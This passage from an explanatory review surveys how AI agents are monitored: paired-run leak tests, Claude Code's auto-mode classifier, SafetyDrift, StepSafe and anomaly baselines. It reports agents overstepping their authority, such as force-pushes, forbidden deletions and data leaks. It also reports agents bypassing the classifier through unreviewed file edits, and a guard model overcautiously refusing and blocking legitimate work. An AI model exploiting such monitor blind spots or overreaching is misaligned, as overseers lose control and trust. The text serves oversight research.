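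A second result from Pandey and colleagues answers this worry better. It concerns agents that act partly at random, as language models do. Suppose a monitor knows which slots are free and that the assistant offered slot 11, but not the private reason. An assistant that chooses freely between the open slots could have made that offer, and so could one that avoids slot 10 whenever there is an interview. The monitor has the same evidence in both cases, so any fixed verdict will be wrong about one of the two assistants.

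The monitor can still make a good guess. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, calculates how good that guess can be. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of leaks that a monitor catches and the share of harmless runs that it passes, so guessing gives 50%. For any monitor that reads one run,

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁)

where P₀ and P₁ are the probability distributions of harmless and leaking runs. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of run look exactly alike and 1 if they never look alike. Suppose a harmless assistant offers slot 11 in 20% of runs and a leaking one offers it in 80%. TV is then 0.6, so the best possible balanced accuracy is 80%. A monitor could reach it by flagging every offer of slot 11, but one harmless run in five would raise a false alarm.

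In practice, language models may fall well short of this limit. Xu had nine of them monitor an assistant that sometimes gave a user another customer's data. In the easiest version, the leaked value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood group in place of a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every such leak without a false alarm, while the models averaged 60.9%. Adding one sentence to the instructions asking whether the value was of the right kind raised the average for seven of the models from 58.9% to 83.8%. A good part of what single-run monitors miss is therefore avoidable.

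### What a single-run monitor can catch

The theorem covers only a narrow class of failure. Pandey and colleagues divide a user's authorisation into five parts: intent (staying within the task), purpose (disclosing only what the purpose justifies), provenance (not relying on forbidden sources), consent (staying within what the user agreed to share) and delegation (using delegated authority only after it is reconfirmed). A sufficiently informed monitor can catch failures of intent, provenance, consent and delegation within one run. It can also catch some failures of purpose, where the agent uses data labelled for a different purpose.

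They arrange monitors on a ladder, in which each level has all the information of the levels below it.

| Level | What the monitor also has | What it can newly detect |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | Only the action itself | None of the failures below |
| P1 | An estimate of what the user wants | An action outside the task |
| P2 | Labels for data and purposes | Use of data labelled for another purpose |
| P3 | A provenance graph | An output from a forbidden source |
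| P4 | The user's consent for each action | A single disclosure beyond that consent |
| P5 | A record of delegated authority | Use of that authority without a new check |
| P5+ | Running totals | Disclosures that together exceed the user's consent |
| P6 | A view of data moving between systems | Labelled data that reaches an output, with some false alarms |
| P7 | Other runs to compare | A disclosure that depends on private information |

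The order of the middle levels reflects how Pandey and colleagues chose to classify failures, but the last step does not depend on that choice. Even with complete information about one run, a monitor needs a second run to detect the calendar leak without false alarms. The researchers also placed six existing guardrails on the ladder based on published designs, without running the software. The best two reached P6, and none of the six compared runs.

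In the office assistant example, a monitor at P1 might detect that opening the refund spreadsheet had nothing to do with the task. A monitor at P6 could trace the bank details from the spreadsheet into the summary, provided that someone had labelled them. Neither monitor would need records of what the assistant did on other days.

A company can sometimes replace the calendar rule with one that a monitor can check from a single run. The leak is possible only because the assistant may choose among several free slots. If the company requires it to offer the earliest free slot, two runs with the same free slots must produce the same offer, and a monitor can check each offer against the calendar. The assistant loses some flexibility, since the earliest slot may not be the most convenient.

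### Tests with judge models and live agents

Pandey and colleagues tested nine language models as judges, using ten variants of the calendar example with three attempts at each. When the judges saw the runs step by step, eight of the nine never blocked anything. Kimi-K2.6 blocked a step in 3 of 30 cases, but it also blocked a step in one of 30 harmless controls, so its blocks probably reflected general caution. All nine blocked an obvious attempt to forward data to an outsider in 30 of 30 cases, so they weren't simply approving everything. When the same models saw both runs together, eight caught the leak in 30 of 30 cases, and Llama-4-Maverick caught it in 17.

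The step-by-step result was expected, since offering a free slot is unobjectionable. The paired result needs more caution because an agent that picks slots at random will sometimes offer slot 10 in one run and slot 11 in the next without leaking anything. The published results don't include how often the judges would flag such a pair.

A second experiment tested small disclosures that add up, which a monitor can catch within one run. A live agent based on Qwen3-30B handled a calendar task in which the user had limited how much it could share in total. Without a guard, it broke the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the user's intent, it still broke the limit in 20 of 60, because each disclosure fitted the task. A guard that kept a running total reduced violations to zero and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs.

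That last guard enforced the same limit that the researchers used to count violations, so its perfect score mainly shows that it worked as designed. A company would first have to decide how much disclosure is too much. The failure also depended on the model, since a Gemma 4 agent never broke the limit, even without a guard. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) reports a related failure among competing agents, where a monitor of delegated tasks missed harm that an agent caused through an authorised action.

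The third experiment tested whether a leading model would leak private reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as the scheduling assistant in 80 runs, in which the free slots stayed the same and only the hidden reason changed. It committed no violations, but the true violation rate could still be as high as 3.7%, at 95% confidence. The test also covered only one kind of task.

The researchers' first analysis of these runs reported a leak, but when they read the raw output, they found that Claude had offered the same slots under both conditions. Their software had been counting a word that happened to appear in different phrasings. An audit that compares runs can go wrong if it measures the wrong feature, even when the statistics look convincing.

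### The cost of comparing runs

Pandey and colleagues conclude that a company that wants to detect such leaks can accept false alarms, audit the agent offline with a range of private contexts, or compare runs while it works. The company could also prevent the leak by giving the assistant only the free and busy times, though this would remove any legitimate benefit of knowing more.

To compare runs, the company would copy the calendar, replace the interview in the copy with an ordinary meeting and run the assistant again. Investigators use the same kind of counterfactual test to trace an action to its cause, but here nobody needs to suspect a particular action first. The company could do this test before the assistant sends its offer, though it would require at least one extra run.

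Xu's experiments suggest that the assistant has to actually be run a second time. When the monitors only predicted what the assistant would have told the user if other customers' data had been different, their balanced accuracy was 50.4%, no better than guessing, and their predictions matched the true answer 1.2% of the time. Balanced accuracy rose to 65.8% with an actual second run, and to 90.0% with a second run and an explicit rule for comparing the two runs.

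Random variation increases the number of reruns the comparison needs. If a private reason changes the probability of an offer by ε, the number needed to detect the change grows with 1/ε², so detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many reruns.

The company also has to decide what to compare. Monitors that compared only the value the user asked for caught 99.7% of leaks in that value and raised false alarms on 0.9% of harmless traffic. They caught only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. When Xu had them compare everything, they caught 90.4% of those other leaks but flagged 75.7% of harmless traffic, mostly because the assistant worded its answer differently the second time. For the calendar, the company could compare the slots, the recipient and any stated reason, and ignore the wording, but it would then miss an assistant that leaked the interview through its tone,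 for example by apologising only when the busy slot was confidential.

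## Judging single actions and whole sequences

Running every task twice to compare the results takes a lot of compute, so most monitors in use judge a single run as it happens. They differ in how much of the run they examine and in whether they use a fixed rule or a language model to judge it.

### How monitors decide

The simplest monitor applies a fixed rule to each call, for example by searching every outgoing message for account numbers. Such a rule takes little compute and gives the same result for the same call, but it covers only the cases someone thought to specify.

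Fixed rules can also cover the order of events. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) presents a monitor that checks an agent's trace against a set of written contracts and can halt the run at the first call that breaks one. For example, a contract might require a person to approve any external email the agent sends after opening a file of bank details.

A step monitor can also use a language model to judge each action, often by comparing it with the request. This lets the monitor handle cases that no rule anticipated, but makes its verdicts less predictable.

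A sequence monitor judges a call together with the calls before it. It can be a language model that reads the trace, or a program that keeps a running record of the agent's actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested such a program on violations that built up over several actions. The program caught 69 of 80 violations, but only 16 without its running record. The runs were scripted variations on a few templates, so they are not 80 independent cases. Other sequence monitors look for known patterns. For example, ChainWatch, described in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), uses a statistical model to match tool calls to six stages of an attack.

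Some monitors inspect a run only periodically. *Cadence* (2026) describes Wink, which has a language model read a coding agent's trace at fixed intervals while the agent keeps working. This saves money and avoids delays, but the agent may do harm before the inspection finishes.

Finally, a company can review sessions after they finish, as OpenAI does with its internal coding agents. This is too late to stop any action in those sessions, but comparing them can reveal leaks that aren't visible in any single session.

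In the office assistant's run, these monitors could raise their first alerts at different points:

| Monitor | Earliest likely alert | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule on outgoing mail | Call 5 | The attachment contains account numbers |
| Step monitor without the request | Call 5 | Opening a refund spreadsheet is routine for some tasks |
| Step monitor with the request | Call 4 | A summary of complaints does not need refund records |
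| Sequence monitor with the request | Call 4 | The same, and it can still connect the bank details to the mail at call 5 |
| Inspection after every fifth call | After call 5 | The mail has already gone |
| Review across sessions | Hours or days later | Other employees' runs may contain the same mistake |

### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode, launched on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*), lets Claude Code work without asking the user to approve each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of approval prompts, and that people who answer many of them stop paying close attention. Auto mode gives approval decisions to a guard, a second language model that Anthropic calls the classifier.

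The classifier does not review reads, searches, or edits to files inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo later. It reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

For each of these actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations because the agent might mislead the classifier, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved something. It also withholds the results of tool calls because they may contain instructions planted by an outsider. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

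Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs. When the classifier also received the explanations and results, it did worse on real cases of overreach. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest cases of overreach, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Even with the chosen design, if an agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the job up or made up its number.

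Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the current documentation, describes some later changes. The classifier now also receives the project's standing instructions. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, it also receives a note on whether there is any. A limit the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", counts as a reason to block. But the classifier rereads the conversation each time, so the limit is lost if compaction removes that message.

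The classifier works in two stages. In stage one, it answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the action, the action goes ahead. If not, stage two judges the same input again, this time reasoning before it answers. Anthropic measured the effect on three sets of actions:

| Measure | Stage one alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
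| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Stage two can only release actions that stage one stopped, so it reduces false alarms at the price of more misses. The trade is understandable, because false alarms add up over a run. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) warns of this for any monitor that gives a verdict at every step. If each call has a probability p of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in n calls is

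1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the false alarm rate is 0.4% per call, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run of 100 calls is 33%. At 8.5%, a false alarm would be almost certain. Anthropic also makes each false alarm less disruptive by telling the agent why it was blocked and letting it try another way. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

The 17% figure rests on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 9% and 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed.

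In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. In one example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier accepted this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history.

If the office assistant ran under auto mode's rules, the classifier would probably not review call 4, because opening a file is only reading. It would review call 5, which sends the mail. The rules block sending sensitive details to a recipient unless the user's own message authorised it, and the spreadsheet's name should be enough to raise suspicion. Auto mode might therefore stop the mail, but the assistant would already have read the bank details.

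### A comparison with people

An automated guard can miss some dangerous commands and still catch more than the person it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or refused an agent's commands. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one command with a clearly dangerous one. The testers refused 143 of these 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers refused only six of the commands that auto mode missed.

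The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more approval questions, while auto mode's rate did not change.

The difference is too large to dismiss, but it may overstate how careless people are with their own work, because the testers were using a special test environment and had little to lose. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which favours a classifier that is better at recognising danger than consent. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rates for the comparison, so we can't tell how often the testers or the classifier would reject safe commands.

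Anthropic also reviewed real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Deliberate attacks were harder to catch. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and auto mode missed 12% of them. The miss rate fell to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate also fell on attacks that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic, so the improvement did not come only from fitting the classifier to known examples.

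### Why an independent test found 81% missed

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as deleting old files or cancelling stale jobs on a shared computer. The requests ranged from ones that named a single target to ones that used phrases like "the stale jobs". For each request, the researchers had a list of targets the agent was allowed to change, and the forbidden targets looked very similar. The agent attempted 253 changes, of which 142 affected a forbidden target. Claude Code's auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81.0%. It also blocked 19.8% of the changes to permitted targets.

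The results of this and the other tests are hard to reconcile until one looks at what each of them counted.

| Test of auto mode | Actions it should have blocked | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% | 0.4%, on separate real traffic |
| Anthropic, commands shown to testers | 1,053 | 11% | Not reported |
| Anthropic, real overeager actions | 52 | 17% | 0.4%, on separate real traffic |
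| Ji and colleagues, all changes | 142 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Ji and colleagues, only changes the classifier reviewed | 91 | 70.3% | 31.9% |

Some of the gap comes from actions that the classifier never received. When the agent could not find the usual command for a task, it often edited the file that listed the jobs or stored objects instead. Auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without review, and 51 of the 115 misses happened this way. These misses are failures of auto mode, but they can't be used to assess the classifier's judgement.

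The choice of cases matters more, since the classifier still missed 70.3% of the forbidden changes it reviewed. Each of Anthropic's 52 actions had seemed wrong to someone at the time or soon after. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose cases at the boundary, where cancelling one job is correct and cancelling a neighbouring job is overreach. They caution against comparing their figure directly with Anthropic's 17%.

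The tests also define a dangerous action differently. Ji and colleagues count any change to a target outside the permitted list as dangerous, however little damage it does. This is close to the definition of overreach if the list matches what the principal actually authorised.

### Rules that nobody stated

A later paper, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on that last point. Its experiment ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of three coding agents. Claude Code's guard missed 13 of 24 forbidden actions (54%), the guard in OpenAI's Codex missed 78 of 84 (93%), and the one in Alibaba's Qwen Code missed 28 of 35 (80%).

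But 132 of these 143 actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the results of earlier calls. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the request did not mention ownership. A guard could hardly have enforced that rule without guessing, although a cautious one might have asked.

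Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating whose objects the agent could change and where. On the same 143 recorded actions, the guards' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the guards also blocked fewer permitted actions. Some improvement was inevitable because the added sentences contained the rules behind the answer key. When the agents repeated the tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

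Other remedies did little without the rule. In a separate comparison that pooled nine models as guards, the miss rate was 58% with the original requests and 62% when the guards also received the results of earlier calls. Stating the rule lowered the miss rate to 9%, and adding the results lowered it further to 2%. Earlier results can show who owns a file, but that helps only if the guard has been told that ownership matters.

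With a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, as the classifier, Claude Code's guard missed 1 of 24 cases instead of 10, but this improvement was misleading. The model refused to answer all 197 stage-two questions, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In a different set of tests, the number of legitimate actions the guard blocked rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

The 81% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary work, as is the 17% figure for vague requests. A company whose staff write requests like "clean up the old files" should expect a rate closer to 81% until it states its rules.

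### Predicting a violation

A guard like auto mode judges the agent's current action. Dhodapkar and Pishori's SafetyDrift monitor instead estimates how likely the run is to end in a violation within the next few steps.

Its running record includes the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions are reversible. Twelve fixed rules turn this record into one of five risk levels. For example, reading sensitive data puts a run at "mild", and an irreversible network action after that raises it to "violated". The recorded data sensitivity and tool power never go down, because an agent can't undo reading a password.

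Dhodapkar and Pishori collected 357 runs and used 285 of them to count how often an agent moved from each level to another in one step. This gives a Markov chain, a model in which the next level depends only on the current one:

| From | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | – | – |
| Mild | – | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Elevated | – | – | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
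| Critical | – | – | – | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Violated | – | – | – | – | 1.00 |

If P is this matrix, the chance of reaching a violation within h steps from level i is the entry of Pʰ in row i and the "violated" column. A run at "mild" can reach a violation within two steps in three ways: immediately, after one more step at "mild", or by way of "elevated". The chance is

0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 0.24

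The chance of a violation within five steps is 46.3%. This chance depends heavily on the type of task, so SafetyDrift uses a separate matrix for each type. In research and communication tasks, a run at the "mild" level has an 85.1% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance is below 5% from any level. The monitor raises an alert when the probability passes a threshold.

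On the other 72 runs, SafetyDrift detected 36 of 38 violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and wrongly flagged 4 of 34 safe runs. It did much better than the monitors that Dhodapkar and Pishori compared it with, but their counts also allow a simpler comparison, in the last row of this table:

| Monitor | Violations detected | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules for risky tools | 44.7% | 55.9% |
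| Claude Haiku, judging each step alone | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Haiku, with the three latest actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |
| Flagging every communication and data-handling run (all 357 runs) | 96.8% | 11.7% |

All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the 157 technical runs. A monitor that used only the task type would therefore have done about as well as SafetyDrift. The experiment does not show that tracking the agent's steps adds anything to knowing the task type.

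In the office assistant example, if the company labels customer records as sensitive, the run reaches "mild" at call 2, and SafetyDrift would raise an alert three calls before the mail. But it would also raise that alert if the assistant read the records and mailed a harmless summary. Its rules ignore a message's content, so they would count that mail as a violation too.

### Telling apart runs of the same task

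A better test would compare runs of the same task, some of which end badly. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) does this with 1,000 written sequences of steps, arranged in pairs. Both sequences in a pair pursue the same task, but one serves a hidden unethical aim. In one of the unethical sequences, a university department publishes its admission criteria, revises their weights and discusses how applicants fit with its staff, all to favour candidates it has already picked. The monitor receives only the steps before the first openly unethical one and has to predict how the sequence ends.

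The researchers scored monitors with F1, which combines the share of bad sequences caught with the share of alerts that are correct. Half the sequences are bad, so a monitor that flags everything scores 0.667.

| Monitor | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| People | 0.907 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 |
| Flagging everything | 0.667 |
| GPT-4o | 0.613 |
| Qwen3Guard, three sizes | 0.175 to 0.261 |

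Qwen3Guard, which was trained to recognise harmful text, did far worse than flagging everything because it did not flag steps that look innocent. Models also usually did worse when they reasoned before answering. Qwen3-30B's score fell from 0.796 to 0.588, often because it judged the steps one by one or accepted anything that looked like proper procedure.

The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers excluded annotators who scored below 0.3. A language model wrote all the sequences, and newer models may do better than those tested. Still, the results suggest that some warning signs appear before any step is clearly wrong, and that general models can use them.

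The researchers calculated that if 8% of sequences were bad, which is closer to real use, only 35% of Gemma3-27B's alerts would be correct. GPT-5.4 would raise no false alarms but would still miss 31% of the bad sequences.

### What counts as detection in time

A monitor can correctly flag a run but do so too early or too late. Pramod and colleagues therefore count a detection as timely only if the monitor's first alert falls within the harm window, which runs from the agent's first harmful commitment to the completion of the goal.

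Their benchmark, published in October 2026, contains about 6,200 conversations. Some involve split goals, and others involve instructions planted in a tool result. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 10% of harmless runs. These results are for monitors based on the model Gemma 4:

| What the monitor judges | Split goals: caught / caught in time | Planted instructions: caught / caught in time |
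|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 78% / 33% | 82% / 62% |
| The intent of all the messages so far | 96% / 17% | Too many false alarms at any threshold |
| The agent's current action, given all the messages so far | 94% / 43% | 99.7% / 95% |
| Quotations that another model picks from the history | 93% / 50% | 99.5% / 90% |

The second monitor in the table detects nearly all the split goals, but only a sixth of them in time. Asking a monitor with the same history to judge the agent's action improves its timing considerably. The rates of timely detection for split goals are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best thresholds after seeing the results. Fixing the thresholds in advance lowered these rates by about 12 percentage points on average.

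Almost all the badly timed alerts on split goals came too early, though it is debatable whether that is a failure. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early alerts and found harmful content before all but one, so most of them responded to real preparation for harm. Many companies would want that warning. The exact start of the window is also uncertain, because language models marked it, and two of them chose the same message in only 67.5% of a sample of 40 runs.

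The best argument against early alerts is that they can flag runs in which the agent would have gone on to refuse. The researchers made copies of the harmful runs, changed so that the agent refuses at the point where it would otherwise have committed to harm. With most of the models they tested, even monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these copies, and stopping those runs would have prevented no harm.

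### Training a monitor to choose its moment

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *STEPSAFE*, trained a guard to decide when to intervene as well as whether to. Before each action, StepSafe can let the agent continue, ask for clarification or stop it. For each harmful run in the training data, a language model marked three steps: the first visible sign of risk, the step that violates the policy, and the last step at which stopping still prevents the harm. StepSafe's score for a decision depends on where in the run it makes it:

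| Point in the run | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any sign of risk | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| After the first sign, before the violation | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| At the violation, with harm still preventable later | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Between the violation and the last chance | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| At the last chance to prevent harm | −1 | −1 | +1 |

During training, the model answers several times at the same point, and the value of each answer is its own score minus the average score of the others. Suppose that at the first sign of risk, three attempts produce "ask", "stop" and "continue", which score 1, 0.5 and −1. The value of asking is then 1 − (−0.25) = 1.25, that of stopping is 0.5 and that of continuing is −1.75, so training makes the model more likely to ask. Answers are compared only with others at the same step, so a mistake late in a run does not count against correct decisions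 made earlier.

Most steps in most runs are harmless, so Gu and colleagues gave harmless and risky steps equal total weight. They also had the model write rules about its own false alarms, explaining why an apparent violation was acceptable. They kept a rule only if it cleared at least half of a sample of similar false alarms and none of the real violations they checked it against.

They tested StepSafe on 4,033 runs from five existing collections:

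| Monitor | Harmful runs not stopped in time | Safe runs left alone |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 34.7% |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 78.5% |
| StepSafe, 4 billion parameters | 27.6% | 80.0% |
| StepSafe, 8 billion parameters | 21.7% | 74.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 82.5% |

ShieldAgent stops nearly all the harm because it interrupts almost two thirds of the safe runs. The smaller StepSafe model improves on StepGuard, the best earlier open model, in both columns. Without special training, GPT-5.6 Sol does better than either StepSafe model, but a small model should be much cheaper to run before every action.

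The smaller model intervened at the last possible step in 29.7% of harmful runs, one step before that in 29.4%, and earlier still in 19.5%. It intervened too late or not at all in 21.3%.

Someone has to decide what the violation is. If the company counts opening the refund spreadsheet as the violation, the best decision at call 4 is to stop. If only the mail counts, opening the spreadsheet is the first sign of risk, and the best decision is to ask.

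### The cost of stopping too early or too late

Suppose a run has a probability p of ending in harm that would cost H, and that interrupting a harmless run costs C. Letting the agent continue has an expected cost of pH, and stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. At the last chance to prevent the harm, stopping is therefore better when

p > C / (C + H)

If a leak of bank details would harm the company 99 times as much as an unnecessary interruption, the company should stop any run with more than a 1% chance of a leak. If the possible harm were only as bad as an unnecessary interruption, it should stop a run only if harm was more likely than not. A single threshold for all tasks would therefore be too strict for some and too lax for others.

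Before its last chance to intervene, a guard can also wait for more evidence. At call 2, the assistant has read 14 customer records, as it might for an ordinary summary. By call 5, the guard can see what the assistant is trying to send and to whom. Waiting avoids false alarms, but it is safe only if the guard recognises the last chance when it comes.

But some harm happens while the monitor waits. Blocking the mail at call 5 would not undo the assistant's reading of the bank details. Stopping late can also leave work half done, for example when an agent has deleted an old set of records but not yet saved the new one.

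Asking is often a good compromise, because it disrupts the work less than stopping and the principal usually knows the answer. In the office assistant example, the best time to ask was before call 4, when a "no" from the employee would have prevented both the reading and the mail. A guard that asked at every call would lose this advantage, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands as they answered more questions.

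## Unusual behaviour and unauthorised behaviour

A guard can ask the employee before call 4 only if it recognises that a summary of complaints does not need refund records. A monitor can also learn how the assistant normally behaves and raise an alert when the assistant behaves unusually. Nobody has to list forbidden actions in advance, so such a monitor may catch problems that no one foresaw. But unusual behaviour is often authorised, so the monitor can raise false alarms, and it can miss unauthorised behaviour that is routine.

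### Baselines and anomalies

A baseline is a description of normal behaviour that a monitor compares new behaviour with. An anomaly is behaviour that is improbable under the baseline.

Bridges, Jamieson and Reed (2017), in *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors*, give an exact version. The baseline is a probability distribution f over possible events. The p-value of an event x is the total probability of all events that are no more likely than x:

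pv(x) = P({t : f(t) ≤ f(x)})

An event is an anomaly if its p-value is at or below a chosen threshold. Suppose 90% of the assistant's past emails went to staff, 6% to the agency, 3% to a supplier and 1% to other outside addresses. An email to the supplier then has a p-value of 3% + 1% = 4%, so it is an anomaly at a threshold of 5% but not at 2%.

An anomaly differs from a rule violation, from overreach and from harm, because something different decides whether each has occurred:

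| | What decides it |
|---|---|
| Anomaly | The baseline and the threshold |
| Rule violation | The wording of the rule |
| Overreach | What the principal has entrusted to the agent |
| Harm | The consequences |

If a manager who is allowed to grant exceptions tells the assistant to mail a price list despite a rule against sending spreadsheets, the assistant breaks the rule but does not overreach. An authorised summary can also do harm, for example if it names the wrong customer. Brömme (2026), in *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes*, warns against treating an anomaly as proof of malicious intent.

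In the office example, all four combinations of usual and authorised can occur:

| | Authorised | Unauthorised |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual** | Listing this week's complaints | Mailing customers' bank details to the agency every Friday |
| **Unusual** | Reading 400 customer records for an approved audit | Mailing the refund spreadsheet to the agency for the first time |

If the assistant has mailed bank details every Friday for six months, the practice is part of its baseline, so the monitor will not raise an alert. It might raise one on the first Friday the assistant leaves the bank details out.

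The audit has the opposite problem. An assistant that usually reads about 14 records will trigger an alert when it reads 400, even though a manager has approved the work. According to *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), false alarms in real use are rarely random and come from legitimate work that resembles an attack.

### Building a baseline

The simplest baseline for spotting unusual behaviour is the agent's own past behaviour. Monitors already use such baselines for people. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) describes a monitor that compares each login with the user's earlier logins and with other users' logins to find unfamiliar devices, locations or services.

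Comparing similar agents can reveal a recurring fault that comparing an agent with its own past would miss. If ten departments each have an office assistant and only one assistant mails bank details every Friday, that assistant stands out. *Hodoscope* (2026) presents a tool that compares groups of AI agents in this way and shows a person the actions much more common in one group than in the others. The comparison fails if all the agents share the fault, as they might if they run on the same model with the same instructions.

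A baseline can also depend on the type of task. Suppose the assistant opens a refund spreadsheet in 1 of every 16 runs overall, but in only 1 of every 4,096 runs that summarise complaints. Call 4 is fairly ordinary by the overall baseline and very rare by the baseline for complaint summaries. But the narrower baseline needs many more runs, because a company with only 200 complaint summaries on record cannot distinguish a 1 in 4,096 event from a 1 in 1,000 event.

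Finally, a baseline can include the order of actions. An agent may often open files of bank details and often mail outside agencies, but rarely do one right after the other.

### Surprisal

Surprisal measures how improbable an event is, in bits:

s = −log₂ p

Each halving of the probability adds one bit. Opening the refund spreadsheet has a probability of 1 in 16 across all the assistant's runs, so it scores 4 bits. Among the assistant's complaint summaries, the probability is 1 in 4,096, or 1 in 2¹², so the same action scores 12 bits.

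A high score does not always indicate an anomaly. If the company has 4,096 customers and the assistant is equally likely to look up any of them, every lookup scores 12 bits and none is unusual. *Dynamically Modelling Heterogeneous Higher-Order Interactions for Malicious Behavior Detection in Event Logs* (2021) makes this point and uses p-values instead of surprisal. The p-value of each lookup is 1, because no customer is less likely than any other. As Bridges and colleagues note, surprisal also varies so much between distributions that a company cannot use the same threshold for different detectors.

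Adding the scores of several events is correct only if the events are independent. In general,

s(x and y) = s(x) + s(y given x)

Suppose that, when summarising complaints, the assistant opens the refund spreadsheet in 1 of 4,096 runs and mails it in half of those. It never mails the spreadsheet without opening it, so mailing happens in 1 of 8,192 runs. Scored separately, opening is 12 bits and mailing is 13. Adding the scores gives 25 bits, or about 1 in 34 million, which makes the pair look 4,096 times rarer than it is. The correct total is 13 bits, because mailing the spreadsheet adds only 1 bit once the assistant has opened it.

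Correct totals can mislead too, because they grow with the length of the run. A hundred routine calls, each with a probability of ½ given the calls before it, add up to 100 bits of surprisal.

### Why agents are hard to profile

A payroll program takes much the same steps every month, and a clerk has a fixed job and regular hours. An AI office assistant may summarise complaints at nine o'clock and plan a conference at ten, and it may make different tool calls even when it gets the same request.

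Shared accounts also make unusual behaviour harder to detect. If forty employees use the assistant through one account, the account's baseline mixes all their work. The finance staff may open refund spreadsheets every day, so call 4 would look normal for the account even though it is very unusual for a complaint summary. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a similar problem with agents on employees' own computers. Many of these agents run with the user's rights inside ordinary programs such as code editors, which also start other programs when no agent is involved.

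A model update can suddenly change an agent's behaviour. *Recursive Governance* (2026) warns that a baseline from the old model may then cause false alarms or, worse, false confidence that the monitor still works. It proposes suspending the agent, discarding the baseline and building a new one before restarting the agent. This is disruptive and requires the company to know about the update. However, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers can change a hosted model without changing its version or the address customers use to reach it.

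The number of alerts can reveal such a change. Bridges and colleagues prove that if events follow the baseline's distribution, the expected number of alerts is at most the p-value threshold times the number of events. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000 and 50,000 calls a day, the company should expect no more than five alerts a day on average. If it gets forty a day for a week, either the baseline no longer fits or the agents are doing many unusual things. The test does not distinguish between these explanations, and it misses changes that leave the number of alerts low.

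The company could update the baseline continuously, but then an agent that oversteps a little more each week would make overreach look normal. If the company updates it rarely, every legitimate change in the work will cause false alarms.

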